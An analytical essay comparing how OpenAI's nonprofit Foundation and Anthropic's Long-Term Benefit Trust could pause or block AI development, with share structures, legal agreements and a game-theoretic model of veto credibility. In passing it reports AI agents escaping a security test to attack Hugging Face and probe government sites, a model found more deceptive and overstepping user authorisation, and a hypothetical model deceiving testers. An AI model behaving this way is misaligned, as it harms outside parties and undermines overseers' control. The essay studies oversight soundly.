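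The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's removal. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024 but not the full report. The firm concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It found that a breakdown in trust had led to the decision, not concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. Altman rejoined the board the same month.

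If that finding is right, the episode did not test whether a board could stop a dangerous model. It did show that a board with undisputed authority could give in within five days to employees who had somewhere else to go. The board's terse explanation probably weakened its position, because it gave employees no reason to think Altman's return would be harmful.

### What the attorneys general obtained in 2025

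The dismissal and its reversal started OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The company's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also investigated.

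In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus and its commitment to its founding principles. But OpenAI had already dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control, under pressure from both attorneys general.

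The two officials allowed a revised plan in October 2025. It turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation and removed the cap on investors' returns. The Foundation received about 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion at the time, and a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft received about 27%.

By September 2026 the Foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign run by lawyers from two advocacy groups. A 1% fall in OpenAI's value would reduce the stake by about $2 billion on paper, twice the minimum the Foundation said in March that it planned to spend over the next year. Most of the Foundation's wealth is in the company it might have to stop, whereas the Guardian's trustees hold an endowment spread over many investments.

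The Foundation's control doesn't depend on the size of that stake. It holds special shares called Class N, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out what they do. The Foundation's board has the "sole" power to appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them. The memorandum doesn't use the word "sole" for removal, so other shareholders may also have some way to remove a director. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to:

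- change its governance guidelines or its stated mission
- sell itself or a material part of its assets
- issue more Class N shares, or create other shares that can vote for directors (with an exception for some shares issued in acquisitions)
- amend its charter or bylaws in a way that singles out the Class N holder for harm

These vetoes protect the structure, much like the Purpose Foundation's veto share, and none of them covers a product.

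When product decisions raise safety or security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than the balancing duty in an ordinary public benefit corporation. A director who voted to release a dangerous model because a delay would lose customers would violate the company's charter.

The rule has two weak points. A director who considers only the mission can still vote for release in order to stay ahead of less careful rivals. Not For Private Gain also points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions it counts as safety and security issues.

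### The committee that can stop a release

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, weeks after the executive in charge of safety resigned and the company effectively disbanded his team (Gulf News' *New committee will spend 90 days evaluating the safeguards*). Altman was an original member. In September 2024 the board reorganised the committee without him, under Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University.

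Under the agreements with the attorneys general, the committee belongs to the Foundation and oversees how the company develops and deploys its models. It can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The company must also sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the directors' papers. He therefore has a good chance of hearing about a release in advance, which the directors of Ben & Jerry's did not have when Unilever sold the Israeli business.

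The agreements mention halting releases but not halting training. The approval right may extend to training, since the committee's oversight covers development, but OpenAI has not published the contract. This matters because a model can do damage before its release.

The committee's authority also depends on the Foundation's board, which granted it in a resolution of 15 September 2024. The same board could presumably narrow that authority or replace the committee's members. The memorandum requires the board only to give the attorney general advance notice of any material change. If the company released a model in defiance of the committee, the Foundation's board would have to sue the company or dismiss its directors, and nearly all the people making that decision would themselves be directors of the company.

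For this reason the attorneys general may be the most important part of the arrangement. California's attorney general can take a dispute over the memorandum to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The Foundation must also give him 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission or a reduction of its Class N rights, which gives him time to object but not a veto. The clauses on Ben & Jerry's mission had no comparable enforcer. But attorneys general are elected, and a successor may care less about OpenAI.

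The committee has used its power at least mildly. Kolter testified in May 2026 in the lawsuit that co-founder Elon Musk brought against OpenAI and later lost. He said the committee had "formally requested a delay" twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the testimony, found it encouraging but noted that little is known about when and why the committee acted.

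This is more than the Reuters trustees can point to. But Kolter described requests that the company accepted, so his testimony doesn't show how the company would respond to an order it strongly opposed.

### Who paused OpenAI in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 AI agents took part. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". Staff resumed such tests on 7 July, days before the attack. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings.

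OpenAI then stopped or delayed work several times:

| When | What OpenAI did | Who explained it publicly | Committee's documented part |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Paused use of its most advanced models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | The company | Oversight of the review of the incident |
| August | Paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August | The company | None known |
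| Late September | Paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | The company | None known |
| 28 September | Shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Saachi Jain, head of safety systems | None known |

OpenAI (2026) said that it was conducting the July review "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) likewise describes the August pause as the company's decision.

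OpenAI's September statement, quoted in the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), uses "we" throughout in saying that the company had permanently stopped one training run and "decided to pause" the rest. OpenAI told Condon, for *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), that it would resume the other training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The company therefore set the condition for restarting and judges whether it has met it.

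The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra fits the committee's powers best, because it concerned a release. Internal tests found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to exceed what users had authorised. Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*), but did not mention the committee in her explanation. Yet the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026). According to the same report, Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents.

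The public record shows that management paused OpenAI and the committee oversaw one review, but the committee may have done more. The two delays that Kolter described became public only because he had to testify, and the committee may have acted just as quietly in September. Managers may also have shelved the model because they expected the committee to refuse it, in which case the committee's power affected the decision without being used. Or the committee may only have heard about the decisions afterwards. OpenAI could clarify which of these happened, and so how much the committee matters, by publishing a short account of its role.

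The pauses are some evidence that a commercial developer will sometimes stop itself. But OpenAI was under heavy pressure from lawmakers at the time, and it had begun releasing the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, only weeks earlier, so it still had a new product to sell. A self-imposed pause also lasts only as long as the company's managers want it to.

OpenAI's written procedures do little to clarify who decides. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) applies its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for judging dangerous capabilities, to GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cyberattacks. Not For Private Gain observes that OpenAI last updated the framework in April 2025. The framework therefore omits the committee's power to require a halt, and it sets no specific safeguards for models at the Critical level.

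### The overlapping boards

The critics' main complaint is that the Foundation and the company have nearly the same directors. In early September 2026 Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board, so the committee's other members were all company directors too. In July OpenAI had added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

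Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because he saw no sign that it had ever made the company follow its values. That overlooks November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, although he was soon reinstated and most of the board's members left.

The critics also say the Foundation lacks the people to oversee the company. Not For Private Gain found no public sign of staff dedicated to that job, and the Foundation had no chief executive. The company must, however, supply for free whatever the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board makes the final decision on what that includes. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Directors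 who sit on both boards must take yearly training in their separate duties, but the company's compliance officer helps give it.

Jennings responds to such concerns by arguing that the agreements give safety priority over profit throughout OpenAI. On safety issues, a director who sits on both boards must serve the mission in both roles, so there is no legal conflict. Shared directors also know what the company is planning, whereas directors who rely on management for information often learn of plans too late. The 2023 board was much more independent than the present one, but it could not make its decision to remove Sam Altman last.

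This defence is stronger on a director's legal duty than on the director's judgment. Someone who has spent a year approving a company's budget and launch plans will find it harder to decide that the launch is a mistake, whatever the charter requires. The Foundation can also stay informed without shared directors, since Kolter gets the same papers but has no vote on the company's board.

OpenAI has since reduced the overlap. On 9 September 2026 Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2021, announced that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the committee. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that neither the industry nor OpenAI was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. The agreements required that, by late October 2026, a second director sit only on the Foundation's board. Christiano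 meets Delaware's version of this requirement if he stays off the company's board. California's version requires a "current" director, which read literally could mean someone already serving in October 2025.

His appointment puts a technical expert who is openly worried about the risks on the committee that can stop a release, but it doesn't change the majority on the board that controls the committee.

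### Plans for a stock market listing

OpenAI confidentially filed for a listing in June 2026, according to AP (2026). At its developer conference that autumn, Altman said the company would not list until it could make confident safety claims about its models. According to Mint's *Sam Altman Reveals Why OpenAI Is Staying Private*, he said that going public during a major change in what models can do might push the company to put investors' expectations ahead of safety. In October, Arroyo (2026) still described a listing as "potential" in *OpenAI poaches another SpaceX sales lead for cybersecurity business*.

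Public reports up to then had not linked the plans to any change in the Foundation's powers. A listing need not weaken them, since Novo Nordisk's shares trade in Copenhagen while a foundation elects the directors. OpenAI would also need the Foundation's approval to sell the public any shares that could vote for directors. But most of the Foundation's board members would also be running the listing as company directors, and the board could give that approval or even give up the Class N shares. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contract would survive a listing.

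Altman's argument also applies to private investors, who expect a return too. When he made it, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from them at a valuation of around $1.4 trillion. If OpenAI went public, it would also have a share price that could fall within minutes of a halted release. Public shareholders would probably want to know why a major model was late, so outsiders might learn of the committee's next delay without waiting for a trial.

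## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trustees are more independent of the business than the people who oversee OpenAI, because they don't run the company and have no financial stake in it. They also have less direct power over its models, because their special share doesn't let them block a release. They choose most of the directors, and the board decides what the company trains and sells.

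### The design of 2023

Anthropic's founders planned an outside check from the beginning. Investment documents from 2021 provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. Anthropic and its lawyers then looked for weaknesses in the plan and turned the committee into a trust. Anthropic changed its charter to create Class T shares, which only the trust holds, and then explained the arrangement publicly in 2023.

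The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware's common law. It shares Anthropic's purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits over the long term. Willison (2026) compared versions of the company's charter and found that the 2021 one referred instead to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". The newer wording suits trustees who worry about distant harm, but both versions commit the company to developing AI. A trustee could easily defend a temporary halt as responsible development, but would find a permanent one much harder to defend.

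According to Morley and colleagues, the trust agreement can be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Both would lose money if AI development paused, so they are more likely to sue the trustees for intervening than for failing to intervene.

The trust was to elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised it a majority within four years. The trust's Class T stock also entitles the trustees to notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business.

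Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center and Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so the company's influence over who serves should fade with time.

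Anthropic called the trust an experiment and made it possible to undo, reasoning that people rarely get a structure like this right the first time. Most changes would need the agreement of the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders. But a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority would rise as the trust gained seats.

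Anthropic also said it expected the trustees to leave everyday decisions and ordinary commercial strategy alone and concentrate on extreme events. For example, they could make sure that the company's leaders had an incentive to check future models for catastrophic risks instead of racing to be first to market. A pause over a dangerous model would fit that role.

### From one director to a majority

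The trust was slow to use its power. It elected its first director, Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the data company Confluent, in May 2024. It appointed Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, a year later. Directors chosen by the trust became a majority of the board on 14 April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis.

In 2026 Kingston, a business ethics professor, reviewed whether Anthropic had kept its promise that the trust would elect a majority of the board by September 2027, and answered "Kinda". Anthropic met that deadline about 17 months early. But for more than two and a half years after the announcement, other people controlled the board, and the trustees could only try to persuade it.

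By October 2026 Shah, the chair, was the only one of the first five still serving. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the others:

- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security and joined in October

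The fifth seat was empty, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was no longer on the list of trustees. He is a legal scholar, and Anthropic had praised his background in law and international affairs when it announced his appointment. Christiano, who had led an AI safety research group, left in 2024 and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The new trustees have held serious jobs and have little obvious reason to please Anthropic. But none of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety, which the company still names first among the subjects trustees should know. Trustees without that expertise can hire or consult experts, but they will find it harder to contradict the company's own researchers about whether a model is dangerous.

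### Five classes of share

In September 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a structure that would give its seven co-founders collective control of most shareholder votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Directors chosen by the trust already held a majority of the board, so the board could not have supported the plan without at least one of them.

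Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with the American securities regulator on 26 October, sets out five classes of share:

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and other shareholders | General matters, one vote a share, and never more than 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes, the same as Class A |
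| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | The election and removal of directors who fill a majority of the board's seats | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes, including the election of the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

Class N shares generally convert to Class A shares when their holder sells them to an unrelated buyer. Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund holds roughly 5% of the company, but it has no ordinary vote because its 846.8 million shares are all Class N.

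The Class F share keeps 50.1% of the votes however many shares the company issues. The company tells investors that Class A holders generally "will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a shareholder vote. Without Class F, selling new shares would have diluted the founders' voting power. The founders own about 10% of the company, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake.

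Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each continuing founder has one vote in the founders' company, and a majority normally decides how to vote the Class F share. If there is no majority, the Class F votes generally divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if one founder has left and the other six split three to three over a board candidate, and Class A holders favour the candidate by 60% to 40%, the Class F votes also divide 60% to 40% and the candidate wins. While all seven founders remain and vote, they can't tie on a yes-or-no question, so outside shareholders are unlikely to decide anything this way for some time.

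Class F can also end if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final prospectus, reports that the company takes the share back without payment after another 450 days. The founders' control could therefore last about 18 months after the group has shrunk to two. Dissolving the founders' company can also end Class F.

The trust's share has no expiry date. After Class F ends, Class A holders would elect the remaining directors and the trust would still choose the majority. The board would divide into three groups with three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report. Staggered terms could weaken the trust as well as hostile bidders, unless the charter preserves the trustees' right to remove directors without cause.

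The prospectus also denies the trustees authority over daily management and setting strategy, leaving them to choose directors and give advice, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz adds on his blog, Thezvi, that the rules for one of the trust's board seats are more complicated than those for the others, so the trust's board majority may be less secure than it appears.

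Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, as planned. It sold the shares at $83, and trading opened at $111.50, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion. Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that the sale had closed and that the banks had bought a further 147 million shares. The buyers hold roughly 7% of the company.

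### Who can overrule the trust

The trustees' power is only as secure as the rules for changing it, and these seem to have changed with the listing. In June, Fortune (2026) reported on a legal paper that preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's because a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. A threshold of 85% of the votes circulated before the listing, but at best it described the old charter.

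In a close reading of the S-1, Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust. Libnanews reports more cautiously that Class T has its own conditions for amendment. The two accounts are compatible, and Mowshowitz's reading would explain the purpose of Class E, which Popular AI describes as a vote on specified protections. The majority each group would need is less certain than which groups are involved.

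If Mowshowitz is right, outside investors can no longer end the trust by themselves, and the people who could overrule the trustees work at the company. Employees would then decide a dispute between the founders and the trustees, because the founders' 50.1% would not be enough. The weight of an employee's Class E vote depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. Staff who have given up part of their personal gain therefore have more say, but the charities they chose would still lose money if a pause lowered the share price.

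If the override works through an ordinary charter amendment, which the board has to propose, the trustees could also try to stop it by choosing directors who would refuse. But Anthropic designed the 2023 override to work without the trustees' consent, so the charter or the trust agreement may provide a way around the board.

Anthropic allowed an override, which in itself weakened the veto that the holder of a single special share normally has over changes to that share's rights. The Reuters trustees, by contrast, can refuse any change to their deed.

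### From the trustees to a halted training run

Suppose Anthropic is training a model that has started to deceive its testers, and the trustees want the run to stop.

The trustees have to hear about a training run before they can act on it. Their right to notice covers actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. A merger clearly qualifies, but training models is an AI developer's ordinary business, and a lawyer could reasonably argue that one more run doesn't significantly alter it. The trustees would then depend on what directors and managers told them as advisers. According to *The Filing*, a post on the anonymous blog thesythesis.ai, they can also request an outside review of the company's risk reports, which would help with a model whose dangers develop slowly.

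The trustees also have to agree with each other. While one seat is empty, the four remaining trustees could split evenly, in which case the training run would probably continue.

They would probably talk to the directors next, which might be enough. The board has a safety and risk committee whose members in October were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan's career gives some reason for hope, because drug companies regularly abandon products when trial results look bad, though he also knows what that costs them.

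If the directors refuse to pause, the trustees can replace those the trust elects. On a board of seven, as in the earlier example, one reluctant appointee could be enough to block the pause, and the trustees couldn't instruct that person's successor.

The listing makes this step more public, because an American listed company generally has four business days to report that a director has been removed. Shareholders would soon learn of the dispute, and the trustees would then be arguing their case while the share price fell. Publicity could also help the trustees by alerting regulators and staff to the danger.

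If a majority of the board votes to pause, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has to carry out the decision. He and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, sit on the board and could vote against a pause, but the majority would outvote them. The founders can't use the Class F share to remove the trust's directors. If Dario Amodei ignored the decision, the board could dismiss him. The trust can't dismiss him directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out.

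OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, then gave way to its staff and reinstated him within five days. According to TIME, people then kept asking Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, whether the same could happen at his company. Anthropic's structure removes one weakness of OpenAI's. Its trustees are separate from its directors, so if the directors give in or resign, the trustees can appoint others. But Anthropic's founders and staff could do more than threaten to leave, as their counterparts at OpenAI did. On Mowshowitz's reading, they could also vote to take away the trust's power.

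Such a vote would probably take longer than replacing a director, so the trustees might get a pause of a few weeks even if the founders and staff eventually overruled them. That could be long enough to finish testing a model or to tell a government what the model can do.

Money would be less of an obstacle for Anthropic than it was for most companies whose owners faced similar choices. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Its listing raised about $92 billion before fees, based on share counts in Anthropic (2026) and its later announcement, and a private sale to companies including Nvidia and Microsoft raised another $26 billion. The company has promised around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel, according to Wall Street Journal figures quoted by Mowshowitz. That comes to between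 $45 billion and $64 billion a year, so the money could cover those payments for about four years with no revenue. Mowshowitz puts the total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, which would shorten that to two or three years.

Anthropic could keep selling older models if one were stopped, so a pause of several months looks affordable. The trustees would more likely hear that a pause would make Anthropic fall behind its rivals. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as putting recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones, at the core of the business plan. Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

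The founders can pause development much more easily than the trustees can make them pause, because the trustees' route is slower and less certain. Management can stop a training run without asking the trust, and investors who object can't vote out the founders or the trust's directors. Anthropic warns shareholders that its public benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities.

### The pledge to pause

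Until 2026 the trustees could have cited Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, which committed the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a model's dangerous capabilities. A new version without that commitment took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Transformer, a publication about AI, titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

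One argument for this change is that a pause achieves little if a less careful rival carries on. But the leading developers are usually close together, so a company that pauses only when it is well ahead may almost never pause. Close competition also tempts developers to cut corners, so the exception applies when a pause is most likely to matter.

The new policy makes the trustees' job harder. Previously, a trustee who wanted a halt could have told the directors that the company was breaking its word. Now the trustee would have to persuade them to do something the policy no longer requires, and management could cite the policy in reply.

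The trustees could have done little about the new policy when it was adopted. Under earlier versions, the board approved changes after consulting the trust, so the trustees could advise against a change. Directors they had chosen did not become a majority of the board until seven weeks after the new policy took effect. Since April the trustees have been able to choose directors who would restore the pledge. The company has instead offered something narrower. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 to mean that the company would accept outside evaluators working inside it, but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too.

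Anthropic's best-known act of restraint is weak evidence of the trust's power. In the spring of 2026 the company gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The trustees may well have influenced this decision, because part of their job is to advise the company on reducing AI's risks. But management was willing to limit the release, so the episode doesn't show what would have happened if the trustees had wanted to restrict Mythos and the founders had wanted to sell it.

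### Whether the trust is powerless

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, was the best-known early criticism of the trust. It objected mainly to secrecy. Anthropic had published neither the trust agreement nor the size of the supermajority that could overrule the trust, so outsiders could not tell whether the trustees could do anything that stockholders disliked. The essay did not argue for giving the trust as much power as possible, and accepted that someone might need to step in if the trustees behaved badly.

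The events of 2026 settled part of this. The trust does elect a majority of the board, and the prospectus, for which Anthropic is legally liable, describes the share classes and their powers. "Powerless" is therefore too strong a word for a body that can replace most of the board of a company worth $2 trillion. The critics were right to worry about the override, but they expected investors to hold it, and it now seems to belong to the founders and employees.

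Anthropic's original defence of an override still has some force. Five trustees who choose their own successors and have no owner above them could become careless, or use their position for some cause of their own. The paper that Fortune described treats the investors' power to end the trust as an advantage, since investors will more readily fund an unusual structure if they can escape from it. But the override can be used against good trustees as well as bad ones, and investors would be most tempted to use it against either kind just after they had ordered an expensive pause.

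Mowshowitz also argues that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. On this view, the trustees will choose capable, respectable directors who keep the company honest and well run but won't think to stop a training run. Their choices so far fit that description. Narasimhan, Hastings and Kreps have all run large companies, and none is known mainly for concern about AI. A defender could reply that people are more likely to obey an unwelcome order from an experienced executive than from a researcher, but it is hard to tell from these directors' careers whether they would give one.

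A commenter on the essay distinguished governance that is ineffective by design from governance that looks effective on paper but fails in practice. OpenAI's board failed in practice in 2023, when it had full legal authority and still backed down. The override is a weakness in the design of Anthropic's trust. The trust has had no public test, and its known acts are all appointments.

The trust's position should strengthen as Anthropic's founders leave, because their Class F shares will eventually lapse and the trust's shares will not. But Class F survives as long as three of the seven founders stay, and Mowshowitz expects it to last well past the date by which Anthropic expects AI to have transformed the world.

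## Using a veto for the first time

Anthropic's trustees have never publicly forced the company to stop anything, so outsiders can't tell what they would do about a dangerous model. The Reuters trustees have probably never used their special votes to defeat a resolution. When a veto has never been used, managers may be avoiding whatever it would block, or they may be ignoring it because they don't believe anyone would use it.

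Americans heard both explanations when the presidential veto was new. In *The Provision For The Support of the Executive, and the Veto Power* (1788), Alexander Hamilton predicted that the veto would often have a "silent and unperceived, though forcible, operation", because legislators who expected an obstacle would hold back. By April 1792 George Washington had not vetoed any bills, and Thomas Jefferson warned him, in an opinion printed in *The Works of Thomas Jefferson* (1904), that people were starting to believe "no President will ever venture to use it".

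### Evidence that would tell the two apart

The plans that managers changed are better evidence of whether a veto works than the number of vetoes. If managers withdraw or amend a proposal after consulting the trustees, and record in their own papers that they did so because of the trustees' likely reaction, the veto is working. If risky plans go through unchanged and the papers never mention the trustees, it probably isn't. Approvals of harmless plans aren't evidence either way.

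Some of this evidence comes from CFIUS, a committee of US government departments that examines foreign purchases of American companies for national security risks and can refer a deal to the president, who may prohibit it. The president blocked two deals in 2025. The law firm Clifford Chance (2026) counts seven more that the parties abandoned because of the committee's concerns or the conditions it wanted, and 15 that the committee cleared only on conditions. Counting only formal blocks would miss 22 of these 24 cases.

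CFIUS says it must keep individual cases confidential, but that Congress still requires it to report whether companies that withdrew a filing later refiled it or gave up the deal. The figures can't include buyers who never made an offer. Companies may also give up deals because the president blocks one or two each year, so the abandonments don't show that a veto nobody had ever used would work as well.

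OpenAI publishes no such figures. In November 2025 Kolter, the safety committee's chair, declined to tell reporters whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, citing confidentiality, according to Fortune (2025). Six months later, he testified in court about two requested delays.

The end of a veto can also show what it was preventing. When the golden shares in the English and Welsh electricity companies expired, there was a rush of takeovers. Nobody would want to end a safety veto over an AI developer to find out what it had prevented.

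### When a possible veto deters a company

A simple illustrative model shows how credible a veto has to be to deter a company. The company gains G if it proceeds without a veto and loses K if the trustees veto the plan. If p is the chance of a veto, the company's expected gain from proceeding is (1 − p) × G − p × K, which is positive whenever p is below G/(G + K).

With G = 9 and K = 1, the company holds back only if it puts the chance of a veto above 90%. At 80%, it still gains 1 on average by trying. When a company loses little by asking, even firm trustees should receive some bad proposals and reject them, so a long record without a veto suggests that the trustees are timid, unless nothing risky ever came up.

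Money spent early changes the calculation. Suppose the company must spend 6 to train a model that would then earn 15, so the whole project still gains 9. The table shows gains and losses compared with giving up at that point, except in the last row, which compares them with proposing a safer version straight away.

| The company's position | Gain if nobody objects | Loss if vetoed | Chance of a veto needed to deter it |
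|---|---|---|---|
| It has little to lose | 9 | 1 | Above 90% |
| It is about to spend 6 on training | 9 | 7 | Above 56% |
| It has already spent the 6 | 15 | 1 | Above 94% |
| The trustees would approve a safer version worth 6 | 3 | 1 | Above 75% |

The prospect of a veto deters the company most just before it spends the money on training. Afterwards the 6 is gone whether or not it proceeds, so it may as well try for the 15. The trustees' decision also gets harder then, because a veto would visibly waste the training cost. Managers who doubt that the trustees would go through with a veto therefore have a reason to spend quickly and ask for approval late. Long cloud contracts that a developer can't cancel have a similar effect.

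A holder can counter this by being willing to undo a finished deal. According to Dechert, another law firm, both deals that the president blocked in reviews begun in 2025 had already closed, and he ordered the parties to divest. Such orders raise K for a buyer that goes ahead without asking, but they deter only buyers who expect the president to act.

The last row shows why an offer of compromise can strengthen a veto. If the company expects approval for a safer version, it risks losing 1 for the chance of an extra 3 when it proposes the risky one. To deter the risky proposal, trustees who can only refuse outright need a more believable threat of refusal than trustees who can say what they would accept.

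A veto's credibility depends on what managers have seen the trustees do. Suppose managers think there is a 20% chance that the trustees are firm and would veto a risky plan 95% of the time, and an 80% chance that they are timid and would veto one 5% of the time. The managers would then put the chance of a veto at 23%. If the trustees approve one risky plan, that estimate falls to 6%. If the trustees veto it instead, the estimate rises to 79%, and a second veto raises it to 94%, which is enough to deter even a company with little to lose.

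Vetoes of small plans are weaker evidence, since timid trustees may also refuse something that hardly matters. If timid trustees would block small plans half the time, two small vetoes raise the estimate only from 23% to 48%. A record of small vetoes helps most when the trustees lost something by refusing.

The model assumes that managers care only about money. Many managers at AI developers also worry about harm, and might drop a dangerous plan even without a veto. But a founder who believes that falling behind careless rivals would be a disaster will put G far above the expected profit, so only a near-certain veto would deter them.

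### What a first veto costs the trustees

The trustees have their own calculation to make, and the costs come first:

- Staff may leave or threaten to, as OpenAI's did in 2023.
- The company or its shareholders may sue, and the first case may decide whether the veto is valid at all. Portugal used its golden shares at Portugal Telecom eight days before a court ruled them unlawful.
- Investors may hold back money that the company needs.
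- The people who can change the trustees' powers, or influence who serves, now have a reason to do so.

If trustees use their veto for the first time and it fails, they are worse off than if they had not used it, because managers now know it is weak. After Ben & Jerry's directors failed to get an injunction over ice cream sales in the West Bank, Unilever had less reason to fear them.

Later vetoes should be easier than the first, because the courts will have settled some of the legal questions and staff will have seen the company survive. The trustees who go first face the most difficulty, while their successors and the public get most of the benefit. A trustee on a one-year term can always find a reason to leave the first veto to someone else. Hamilton expected presidents to be reluctant too. He wrote that even a British king, with far more influence, would hesitate to refuse a bill, so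 an official elected for four years would be more cautious still. He thought the greater danger was that presidents would use the power too little.

### Washington's veto of 1792

Washington ended the doubt about the presidential veto by vetoing a bill that divided House seats among the states. The constitution allowed no more than one member for every 30,000 people. Jefferson tried several ratios of people to members, and none produced the numbers in the bill. The bill gave seven states one seat for about every 30,000 people and the other eight one for every 27,770.

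Washington prepared carefully, the historian Lindsay Chervinsky says in BackStory's *The First Veto* (2019). He asked four cabinet members for written opinions, although they were all in town. They split evenly, with Hamilton, who had predicted the veto's quiet influence, favoring the bill. Washington then sent Jefferson and the attorney general to check their reading with James Madison, a leading member of the House. The three of them had to write the veto message without an earlier one to follow.

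According to the National Archives, an attempt to override the veto failed and Congress revised the bill. Congress passed the new version within ten days of the veto. Jefferson later wrote, in a passage Ross quotes in *This Day in History*, that a few of the bill's keenest supporters were angry but the majority were satisfied.

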